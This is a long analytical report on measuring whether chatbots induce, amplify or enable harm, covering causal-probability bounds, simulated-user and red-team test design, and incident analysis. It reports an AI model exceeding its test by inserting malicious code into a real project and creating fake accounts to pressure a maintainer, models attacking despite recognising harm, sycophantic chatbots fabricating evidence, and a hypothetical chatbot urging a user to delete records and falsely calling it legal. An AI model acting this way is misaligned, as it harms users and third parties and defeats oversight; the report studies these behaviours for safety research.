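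So the chatbot with the worst-looking transcript may not be the most effective one. An investigator who applied an objective test by counting ugly tactics in a log could easily misjudge how much pressure the user was under.

Akbulut and colleagues also recorded what people believed beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted separately the people who moved further in the direction they already leaned and the people who crossed the midpoint. This resembles the difference between amplifying and inducing, but the midpoint is a crude boundary, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a change of side while a move from 51 to 99 counts only as greater certainty.

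### From a group to one person

All of these results are averages, but an investigator usually wants to know whether one person who acted after a chatbot encouraged him would have acted anyway. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a harm which followed an exposure would not have happened without it. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how precisely an experiment can determine this probability.

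Let *p₁* be the share of people who act when the chatbot encourages them, and *p₀* the share who act when it does not. If chance decided who received encouragement, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two bounds:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

A lower bound below zero counts as zero, and an upper bound above one counts as one.

Suppose that 30% of people in an experiment act without encouragement and 50% act with it. The lower bound is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5, so at least 40% of the people who acted after encouragement would not have acted without it. The upper bound comes to 1.4, which is capped at 100%, so this could be true of all of them.

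The range is so wide because nobody can observe the same person both with and without encouragement. Some people might act only if the chatbot left them alone. For example, a man who has been toying with a plan might get scared and drop it if the chatbot responds with enthusiasm. The table shows three ways of dividing 100 people that would all produce the same result, with 30 acting without encouragement and 50 acting with it.

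| Encouragement puts off | Act either way | Act only if encouraged | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 people | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| 5 people | 25 | 25 | 25 of 50, or 50% |
| 30 people | 0 | 50 | 50 of 50, or 100% |

If encouragement never deters anyone, the figure is exactly 40%. That falls short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in a civil case. The chatbot would have caused 20 extra acts for every 100 people it encouraged, but any particular person who acted would probably have done so anyway. An investigator could be sure that the chatbot had caused a great deal of harm without being able to identify anyone who acted because of it.

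Persuasion sometimes backfires, so encouragement may deter some people. In Google DeepMind's supplement studies, people who talked to the AI without manipulative instructions were less likely to become surer of their initial preference than people who read the cards. The cards were persuasive too, so this doesn't prove that the AI put anyone off, but it suggests that researchers should check for deterrence rather than assume it never happens.

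The lower bound passes 50% only when encouragement more than doubles the rate at which people act, because the bound depends on the ratio between the two rates, not the difference. In the die experiment, if everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 4% of people without advice claimed a false six, compared with about 16% of those who read the AI's dishonest advice. At least three quarters of the second group's false sixes would then not have happened without the advice, though this is a rough estimate because each group had only about 200 people. Without the advice, some of those people might have claimed a false five instead, in which case the advice made their lie bigger but did not create it.

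The same arithmetic applies to very rare harms. If 1 user in 100,000 would commit some act without encouragement and 4 in 100,000 would with it, the lower bound is again 75%, even though the chatbot makes no difference to nearly all users. A small average effect therefore doesn't rule out that a chatbot caused the harm in a particular case.

### Measuring disposition first

Researchers can narrow the range by asking people about their inclinations before the conversation. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in the invented experiment had already considered the act and 60 had not. The table shows how many people in each group would act.

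| Before the conversation | Act without encouragement | Act with encouragement | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 had considered it | 28 | 32 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 60 had not | 2 | 18 | 89% to 100% |

The totals are still 30 and 50, but the answer for an individual is now much clearer. Someone who had already considered the act would probably have committed it without the chatbot, even if encouragement deters some people, while someone who had not considered it almost certainly acted because of the chatbot. For the whole group, the range narrows from 40–100% to 40–60%.

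After an incident, an investigator can also use evidence of predisposition to work out which row the person belongs in. As in *Jacobson*, that evidence has to describe him as he was before the first contact.

Applying such numbers to a real case also requires assuming that the person resembles the people in the experiment and that the chatbot's encouragement resembles what they received. Real users choose their conversations, and those who seek out encouragement may differ from those assigned it at random. Tian and Pearl showed how to combine an experiment with records of what people do when they choose for themselves, which can solve part of this problem.

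A high probability of necessity means that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the AI. It doesn't show that the AI created the intention, since the user may have had a firm plan and lacked only the means. To separate induced harm from enabled harm, researchers would have to measure people's intentions before and after the conversation, as well as what they did.

People who judge others make some allowance for advice without doing these calculations. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which evaluators could pay to punish people who had acted selfishly. They punished people less if those people had first read advice to be selfish, whether an AI or a human had written it. Presumably, some of the people who were punished less would have been selfish without any advice.

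### What researchers cannot ethically test

No responsible ethics committee would let researchers encourage a random half of their participants to attack someone or hurt themselves. Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible. They invented the charities, investment funds and supplements, and explained the deception to participants afterwards. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor conflicts to limit distress.

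Even experiments on harmless topics can cause trouble if people have not agreed to take part. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI agents to argue with members of a Reddit debating forum who did not know they were in an experiment, and the forum's moderators objected that it was unauthorised. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the persuasive tactics of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment.

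Hypothetical dilemmas let researchers study decisions about killing. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Participants also received recorded messages, presented as an AI's, with answers that went against what most people would choose. When the messages included reasons, they influenced participants about as much as a unanimous group of people did. However, participants didn't have to act on their answers, and changing an answer had no consequences for them.

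There are good reasons to doubt that results about small lies and donations carry over to violence. Falsely reporting a six on a die roll takes a second, hurts nobody in particular and carries no risk, because the roll is private. Most people have strong inhibitions against hurting someone, and an attack usually takes preparation, during which the person can change his mind or someone else can step in. These differences suggest that a chatbot would have far less effect on violence than on cheating.

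Other differences suggest that AI could have a larger effect outside the experiments. The participants were mostly paid volunteers who talked to an AI for a few minutes about a topic the researchers had picked. Some of the people in the lawsuits were young or seriously ill, and talked to a chatbot for months about the most painful thing in their lives. An effect that fades after one conversation may not fade if the person talks to the chatbot again every night. No experiment so far shows whether these differences matter more than the ones that suggest a smaller effect.

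A conventional trial would also be too small to detect very rare harms. Researchers would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 case in 100,000 from a rate of 4 in 100,000. A large AI company has enough users to do this. Before fully releasing a less sycophantic model, it could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how often people in each half start to write about hurting themselves or others. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than they already had. The company would be counting messages rather than acts, and it would have to check that users had not become more or less willing to confide in the new model.

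## Simulated users and the design of red-team tests

Nobody gets hurt when both sides of a conversation are computer programs, so researchers can use simulations to study kinds of influence they could never test on people. The simplest simulated user so far is a few lines of probability theory rather than a language model.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a user who wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but she starts out thinking that "safe" and "dangerous" are equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

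1. She states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like two headlines from that day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them.
4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

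An impartial chatbot picks one of two real headlines at random and reports it accurately to the user. A sycophantic one gives her whichever message will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and makes up a headline if neither real one suits. The parameter π sets the share of replies that are sycophantic. The chatbot is not designed to convince her of any particular opinion.

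At first the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so a message that supports "dangerous" changes her odds like this:

new odds of "dangerous" = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)

Each such message multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each message supporting "safe" divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues define a *catastrophic delusional spiral* as reaching at least 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Starting from even odds, reaching 99% takes twelve more messages for the falsehood than against it.

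Simulated users almost never spiral with an impartial chatbot, because six messages in ten favour the truth. The standard formula for a random walk puts the chance below 1%. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the users spiral, because each message agrees with what the user has just said and her first few statements largely determine where she ends up. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy (π). Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users spiralled than with an impartial chatbot.

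Another chatbot made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user thought. It also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level, so agreeing with the user did damage beyond that done by the false information.

### Two remedies that only partly work

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true headlines but could choose which ones. It caused fewer spirals than one that could make things up, but still more than an impartial chatbot.

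In the model, when the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful sycophant can give her a supporting headline unless both available headlines favour safety. It therefore supports her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she says that vaccines are safe, the truthful sycophant gives her a contrary headline only 16% of the time. If every reply is sycophantic, more than half of the true headlines she hears will support the falsehood once she is about 71% sure of it.

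The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues told her exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but she had to work out during the conversation how often the replies were sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so frequent that she usually noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot.

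Combining the remedies did not remove the effect either. For a user who had been warned, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that made things up, probably because a selection of real headlines looks much like ordinary news.

### How the rational user resembles the law's ordinary person

The rational user is a stricter version of the normally law-abiding person in the objective test. She isn't ill, lonely or gullible, so none of these can explain it if she spirals. Chandra and colleagues treat her resistance as an upper limit on that of real people.

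That claim seems too strong. The simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot, never asks a doctor and cannot get bored and leave. A stubborn person who ignores chatbots would resist better. The unwarned user also reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial, so the warned user is a fairer stand-in for the ordinary person.

The simulated user also starts with some suspicion, since she thinks it as likely as not that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues note that users who start out more confident of the truth spiral less often. If she gave the falsehood no chance at all, she would never state it, the sycophant would never support it, and Bayes' rule would keep her confidence at zero whatever she heard. Unlike Owen's chatbot, which mentioned fire, the chatbot in the model cannot raise a new idea. The model therefore explains how a chatbot could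 amplify a suspicion, but not how it could create one, and it covers beliefs rather than intentions.

### Simulated users with a history

A *simulated user* is usually a language model that plays a user with a set character and aims to test another model. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts. One group came from 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times on boards about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feelings of unreality. The comparison group came from people who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering, and never on the mental-health boards.

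Such people differ in many ways, so the researchers sorted them into bands by posting volume, vocabulary and subject matter, and compared the two groups within each band. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then read five posts by each person and imitated them in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for language typical of the delusion-related boards. In a third set of conversations, the researchers told the tested model the score of the user's latest message.

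| Tested model | Slope, users with delusion-related posts | Slope, comparison users | Slope, first group when the AI knew the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The direction of these slopes is more reliable than their size. If the slopes are changes per turn, GPT-5's slopes and average scores imply that the comparison group started higher than the first group, at about 0.58 compared with 0.40. But Shimgekar and colleagues report that the two curves stayed clearly apart.

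The results suggest that the models amplified delusions more than they created them. The same three models talked to both groups, but scores rose only for simulated users whose posts already contained this sort of language. If the models often created delusions from nothing, the comparison group's scores should have risen too. However, rare cases of creation might not show up in the average, and a conversation about cooking gives a chatbot little to build on. Some of the comparison conversations also came from existing collections of chats, so the groups differed in more than the users' history.

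The AI's replies clearly made a difference. The best evidence is the third set of conversations, in which the simulator was the same but the score fell. But GPT-5-nano had five unsettling posts and an instruction to imitate them, so it might have played the part more strongly as the conversation went on, whatever the AI wrote. Without a neutral partner for comparison, we can't tell whether the ordinary replies raised the score or the better-informed replies lowered a score that would have risen anyway.

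Simulations of this kind cannot establish what people would do, because a simulated user does not lose sleep and has no family to ask what is wrong. Shimgekar and colleagues call their conversations stress tests, and say that a lower score means less delusion-related language, not weaker delusions. The score may also partly measure the topic, since the classifier was trained on the same boards that supplied the first group of users.

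### Replaying real users' messages

Researchers can avoid inventing the user's words by taking them from real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, collected in the project behind the earlier study of delusional spirals. The test has 589 conversation histories, mostly about 20 messages long. At each user message, the tested model sees the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. The test discards the reply after another model scores it, so the user's next message still follows what the original chatbot wrote.

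Every model gets the same user, so differences in the scores come from the models (or from errors in the scoring). 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies fell into the delusional category, compared with 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when the researchers ran it again, compared with 86.2% for the original replies. Moore and colleagues had picked these conversations because they went badly, so a second attempt would probably look better even from an identical model. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories that the test left out.

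When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test with short conversations could therefore miss much of what happens to someone like Owen after three weeks.

*DelusionEval* measures a chatbot's conduct, much as the objective test does. Like any replayed log, it can't show how the user would have responded to a better reply. It also starts in the middle of a conversation that another chatbot has shaped, so a model that scores badly may readily continue a delusion without ever starting one.

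### A test that separates the three categories

To tell induced, amplified and enabled harm apart, a tester has to vary both the user's starting intention and the conversation partner. The closest published design is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They crossed five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as validation or help with something risky, and ran each combination three times on nine chatbots. The chatbots' behaviour was significantly less concerning when the simulated users were psychologically healthy.

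However, being vulnerable is different from having an intention, and even the healthy users wanted one of the same six things. The scores also measure only the chatbot's behavior, so they don't show how much the user changed.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying intention by testing the same six characters at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts and then with an explicit plan. When the user had a plan, the share of conversations with at least five harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3. Testing only one stage would have missed these opposite changes, though Liao and colleagues caution that the simulated user or the scoring model may explain part of the difference. All six characters start with suicidal thoughts, so the test cannot show whether a chatbot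 would induce such thoughts in a user who had none.

A fuller design, proposed here, would use three kinds of simulated user. The first, like Owen, has a grievance but no thought of arson. The second has pictured the fire but is undecided. The third, like Karl, declares his plan. Each user talks to the tested model, talks to a neutral partner that listens and asks open questions without giving opinions, or talks to nobody and writes the same number of diary entries instead.

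The tester records who first names the act and counts how often the model gives practical help. Raters who do not know which partner the user had assess his intention before, during and after the conversation. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 users in each condition end up intending to set the fire.

| User at the start | Tested model | Neutral partner | No partner |
|---|---|---|---|
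| No intent | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Undecided | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| Declared plan | 96 | 80 | 95 |

The top row is evidence of induced harm. Twelve users who started with no harmful intent formed one after talking to the tested model, compared with one user in each of the other conditions. Suppose the model named arson first in nine of the twelve conversations, and the user made a passing remark about it in the other three. Those three still count as evidence of induced harm, because users who talked to a neutral partner made similar remarks and hardly ever formed a plan.

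The tested model amplified intent among the undecided users. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity, at least 55% of those who decided on arson after talking to it would not have done so with the neutral partner. For users who started with no intent, the lower bound is 92%. Both bounds apply only to the simulated users.

In the bottom row, the model had almost the same effect as a diary, but the neutral partner led 15 more users to drop their plan than the diary did. If the model also gave practical help in 40 of its 100 conversations, the tester has found a serious problem of enabled harm that the intention scores alone would not show.

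Unlike an experiment on people, a simulation lets a tester restart the same simulated user with a different partner as often as she likes. She will need many runs, because zero induced cases in 100 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The conversations should also extend over several sessions, since Owen's chatbot did not mention fire until the third week. SIM-VAIL stopped after ten turns at most.

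### Keeping the simulated user's aims steady

If the top row had been 12, 11 and 12, the tested model would not be the cause, because the users would have been forming the intention whatever they talked to. A tester who had run only the first column would have mistaken a fault in the simulator for a fault in the model.

Simulated users do drift like this, at least on ordinary tasks. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated users given tasks such as booking a flight or returning a purchase failed to follow parts of their instructions 10–40% of the time. Some forgot or confused parts of the goal, and others contradicted it, for example by inventing credit card details when their instructions specified that they had none.

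The neutral partner and the diary catch drift that is the same in every condition, but drift can also depend on the partner. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, kept the simulator fixed and changed only how the assistant worded its replies. The simulator followed its instructions correctly in 62.8% of runs when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, which reminded the simulator of where it was. In a test for induced harm, the simulator could forget more with a terse neutral partner than with a talkative tested model, and that difference would look like the tested model's influence.

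Keeping written notes helps the simulated user. When Teja and colleagues made the simulator record what it had tried and what to do next before each message, the success rate was above 90% with every style of reply. But the smallest simulator they tested got worse, so the method needs checking on whichever model plays the user.

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) shows that a simulated user can be difficult without changing what he wants. The system tracks each part of the user's goal, plans an awkward way to pursue it and then writes the message. Other models check that the user has given the necessary information, stayed consistent and kept seeking his goal. The researchers discard and rerun conversations that fail these checks. On one set of online shopping tasks, the chance that Gemini 3.8 Flash would succeed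 in all four of four attempts fell from 32% to 10%, even though the users' goals were the same.

A test for induced harm can't fix all the user's aims, because the partner must be able to change one of them. A sensible compromise is to fix Owen's history, character and reason for opening the chatbot, and let only his intention to harm vary. The tester would then look for the message that preceded each change in intention, and exclude runs where it changed for no visible reason. She should apply that rule to all three partners without knowing which is which, or she could easily exclude the results she doesn't like.

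Test designers must also decide how easily the simulated user should be persuaded. Language models tend to make overly cooperative users, and if Owen agreed with everything, any chatbot would look dangerous. Realistic wording does not solve this. Clinicians who rated SIM-VAIL exchanges called only 1% clearly artificial, but a message can sound human and still differ from what a real person would have written after three weeks of flattery.

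Researchers can check whether simulated users react realistically by running them through an experiment already done with people, such as the one by Cheng and colleagues on real quarrels. Flattery raised those people's ratings of how right they were by about one point, so simulated users who shift by four points are too easy to persuade. A large mismatch would be a good reason not to trust the simulated users, although a close match on quarrels would not prove that they react realistically to talk of arson.

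### When the tester is the provocateur

Red-teaming reverses the roles of a chatbot case, making the tester the undercover agent and the model the target. A tester who presses hard enough learns what the model can be brought to do, but not what it does with ordinary users. As with police stings, a high success rate may be due as much to the agent as to the target.

Many simulated users are instructed to pressure the AI they are testing. In SIM-VAIL, the model playing the user had to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure, and it could end the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. This is a good way to find failures, but the share of simulated conversations that fail doesn't estimate how often real ones do.

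In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) usefully measured the pressure in their own tests. Ten of their experts rated the pressure in 86 conversations from 1 (minimal) to 4 (extreme). The average was 2.77, and 70.9% of the ratings were significant or extreme. In a smaller comparison, adversarial instructions raised the share of failures from 35.9% to 39.8%, but the uncertainty range was from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 12, so it is still unclear how much the instructions mattered.

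When nearly every conversation fails, the failure rate can hide even a large effect of pressure, and the number of turns before the first failure is more informative. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) compared a fixed progression of pressure on a chatbot in mental-health conversations with probing that adapted to the chatbot's replies. It reports that 87.3% of conversations under the fixed progression crossed a safety boundary, after 9.21 turns on average, and that adaptive probing changed the rate little.

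At a minimum, testers should report:

- the simulated user's full instructions, including any order to seek failures
- who first raised the harmful act
- how often the user repeated or reworded a request after the model resisted
- the turn of the first failure and the rule for ending a conversation
- how many runs they discarded, and why
- results for the same users without any pressure.

How hard simulated users press can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose that model A fails with 2% of users who don't press and 60% of those who press hard, while model B fails with 8% and 30%. A test in which every simulated user presses hard would rank A as twice as dangerous. But if only one real user in 100 presses hard and the rest don't press, A fails with about 2.6% of all users and B with about 8.2%. To calculate these rates for a real product, a developer would have to estimate from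 chat logs how many users press, and how hard.

A tester could borrow the English courts' standard for sting operations and ask whether the simulated user pressed the model harder than real users do. A court might stop a prosecution that relied on such pressure, but a developer has no reason to discard the test result. Entrapment law protects defendants from unfair punishment, while a model that fails even an unfair test needs fixing.

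Some real users do press very hard. A person in crisis may ask the same thing fifty times in a night, and someone with a plan like Karl's has a strong reason to keep trying. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) found in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* that harm can also build up over several turns, although their "amplification" means making already malicious users more capable, which is enabled harm in this report's terms. With hundreds of millions of users, pressure that looks extreme in a test will happen somewhere every day, and it is much better for a tester to find the failure before a user does.

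## How to analyse an incident

When a user runs into a failure before any tester does, an investigator has to work backwards from a single harm, usually with one set of chats and no comparison group. She can use the two entrapment tests to decide the order of her analysis. The procedure proposed below is based on the factors courts use, but no court, company or regulator appears to have adopted it.

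### A procedure in seven steps

1. Fix the time of first contact, meaning the user's first message to the chatbot on any account, including chats he later deleted. If he asked it for recipes for a year before he mentioned his grievance, record both dates.
2. Collect evidence from outside the chats of what he was ready to do before then. Actions count for more than words, and a remark about this particular act counts for more than general anger.
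3. Mark who first raised the act, the target, the means and the time. Record each separately, since a user may name the target and the chatbot the act.
4. Mark where the chatbot encouraged the act, returned to it after the user had dropped it, steered him away from other people or made false claims in its favour. Mark its refusals and referrals to help too, and what it wrote next.
5. Mark where the user hesitated, what troubled him and how the chatbot replied.
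6. Judge the two tests separately. Was this person ready to commit the act before first contact? Would the chatbot's messages have created a substantial risk that someone who was not ready would commit it?
7. Choose a category, say how confident you are, and list the evidence that would change your mind.

Ideally one person reads the chats and another gathers the outside evidence, and neither sees the other's material until both have written down a judgement. A reader who already knows about an old threat will tend to interpret ambiguous messages as signs of a plan.

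### A worked example

In a hypothetical incident, Nadia runs the office of a small removals firm. On Friday 15 May she deletes its customer records, and the firm loses weeks of bookings. Her chats about work contain ten messages.

| No. | Date | Content | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May | Nadia writes that the owner has made his nephew manager, and asks for help with a complaint | Lawful request |
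| 2 | 4 May | The chatbot drafts the complaint and adds that the firm would collapse without her | Flattery |
| 3 | 9 May | Nadia reports that the owner ignored it, and wants the firm "to feel it" | Grievance, no act named |
| 4 | 9 May | The chatbot replies that such men notice only when something they need disappears, like the customer records | Encouragement; first mention of act and target |
| 5 | 9 May | Nadia answers that her colleagues would lose work, and that she may talk to her sister | Hesitation |
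| 6 | 9 May | The chatbot predicts that her sister won't understand, and assures her that deleting records she compiled is legal | Isolation; false claim |
| 7 | 12 May | Nadia asks how to make sure her login still works on Friday night | First mention of means and time |
| 8 | 12 May | The chatbot declines to help with that and suggests an employment adviser | Refusal; referral |
| 9 | 14 May | Nadia writes that she has probably gone off the idea | Hesitation |
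| 10 | 14 May | The chatbot tells her that the owner is counting on her to back down, and that she will regret it | Repetition; encouragement |

The investigator finds two pieces of evidence from before first contact on 4 May. On 28 April, Nadia texted a former colleague that she would wipe the customer list and leave if the nephew got the job. On 1 May, the day after he got it, she asked the firm's IT contractor whether deleted records could be recovered.

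Under the subjective test, Nadia was probably predisposed. She had named the act and the target and had looked into whether the damage would last. But her first request was for help with a complaint, and she wavered twice, the first time out of concern for her colleagues rather than fear of getting caught. A prosecutor who had to prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt might well fail.

The chatbot does badly under the objective test, because plenty of employees with an ordinary grudge and no thought of sabotage might have gone along with what it said. Message 6 falsely assured Nadia that the act was legal, which could have been entrapment under the Model Penal Code if an official had done it knowingly. Message 10 then revived a plan she was giving up.

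The tests disagree, and the best category is amplified harm, with moderate confidence. Enabled harm fits poorly because the chatbot refused the one practical request and did far more than fail to object. Someone who had only the ten messages would probably have chosen induced harm, because in them the chatbot is the first to mention the deletion.

New evidence could still change the category.

| If the investigator learned that | Subjective test | Category |
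|---|---|---|
| Nadia had deleted a chat from 20 April in which the chatbot suggested wiping the list | Both pieces of earlier evidence now date from after first contact | Probably induced |
| Nadia asks the contractor about backups every month as part of her job | Only one angry text remains | Induced or amplified, low confidence |
| Nadia had tried to delete the records on 2 May and failed | Almost certainly predisposed | Amplified, high confidence |

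None of these discoveries would make the chatbot's five messages any safer for the next user.

### Running the conversation again

*Counterfactual replay* means restarting a recorded conversation from a chosen point many times, with a different model version or with one fact changed. Suppose that on 6 May, in a separate chat about training for a race, Nadia had asked the chatbot to push her whenever she wanted to give up, and it had stored that as a memory. A developer could replay the work chats from message 9. If the original model urges her on in 70 of 100 runs with the memory and in 12 of 100 without it, then message 10 was typical of that model in that situation, and the memory was a large part of the cause. If a newer model urges her on in only 3 of 100 runs with the memory, the developer has probably fixed most of the problem.

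The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used this method to analyse an incident from its own testing. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The case illustrates only the method, because the model did not persuade a user of anything.

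In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a summary of the model's earlier work, the kind models write when a task outgrows their memory. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up its tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the rules of the test.

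With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

During the incident, the model described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise. The replays suggest that correcting this mistake would have made little difference. Reading the original log could not have established this, and a reader might reasonably have expected a correction to prevent the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they lack the details of its training needed to confirm this.

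The researchers also replayed the incident with other models. Six of the seven in the comparison often attacked, even though they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct. The researchers left out an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, because it was too aware of the simulation. A newer model can therefore look safer in a replay than it would be with a real user.

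Replay tests only the chatbot's side of a conversation. If the newer model answers message 9 by telling Nadia that dropping the idea is wise, that doesn't show how she would have responded to the same answer on 14 May. She has since read the original reply, and if the investigator asks her now, she has an obvious reason to say that she would have stopped. So replay is very useful for the objective test, but it can't replace the evidence from April.

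### What the record leaves out

Police stings often leave a less complete record than chatbots do. The informant in the Newburgh case, for example, did not record his first meetings with Cromitie. But a court can cross-examine an informant about what he was trying to do. An investigator can question a chatbot too, but the AISI replays are a good reason to give its answers little weight, because what Mythos 5 said about the attack poorly predicted whether it would attack.

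A chat log also has gaps, which are easy to miss because the visible messages look complete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to explain or reproduce an incident. The paper is about AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, but most of the list applies to chatbots. It includes the user's messages, the exact model version, its settings and the *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

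If the system prompt is missing from the record, someone marking who raised a subject first can get it badly wrong. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nobody could have traced this to the system prompt from the visible messages alone. Stored memories cause the same problem, as with Nadia's race training.

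The version matters because a model can change while keeping its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. An investigator who replays a chat from that week on a later GPT-4o is testing a different version of the model.

Companies also delete records. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Owen set his fire 25 days after his first message. If an investigator had asked for his chats ten days after the fire, a 30-day limit would already have removed the first five days, which are the most useful for judging his disposition. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies set a default retention period, store records of riskier uses for longer, and extend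 the period once an investigation looks likely. For chatbots, weeks of escalating grievance would be a sensible reason to extend it.

Users may delete chats out of shame or to hide a plan, and the investigator cannot tell which from the gap alone. When a party to a lawsuit selects the excerpts, the investigator should at least ask for the messages just before and after each one and for the total number of messages.

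Hindsight is a problem even when the log is complete. Once we know that Nadia deleted the records, her wish for the firm "to feel it" reads like a threat, though many people type something similar and never act on it. One remedy is to mix her log with logs from users who had similar complaints and did nothing, cut them all off before the outcome, and ask readers which users worry them. If they can't pick her out, the warning signs were weaker than they look now.

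Some users don't mean what they type. They may be writing a thriller or testing whether the chatbot will go along with them. Real names and dates from the user's own life, or steps taken outside the chat, suggest that the user is serious. But a story can turn serious halfway through, so a fictional opening doesn't prove that the later messages are fiction.

### What incident databases and reporting laws ask for

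Hardly any of this information reaches public records. The AI Incident Database collects publicly documented allegations of harm involving AI and does not rule on every factual claim (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). An entry about Nadia would depend on what journalists had found out about her.

Several classification schemes are applied to the entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes one that connects a system's goals and methods to the technical causes of its failure. Another, from MIT, has fields called "entity", "intent" and "timing". "Timing" records whether the risk arose before or after the AI was deployed, not when a user formed an intention, and "intent" records whether the risk was intentional. "Entity" comes closest to recording the AI's role, but its options are human,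 AI or other, which don't fit a harm that a person and a chatbot produced together well. A third scheme records whether a minor was involved. None of these fields covers what the user was disposed to do beforehand or who first raised the act.

Reporting laws for the largest AI models are no better on this point. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Under the definitions in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), these are:

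- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds
- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)
- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

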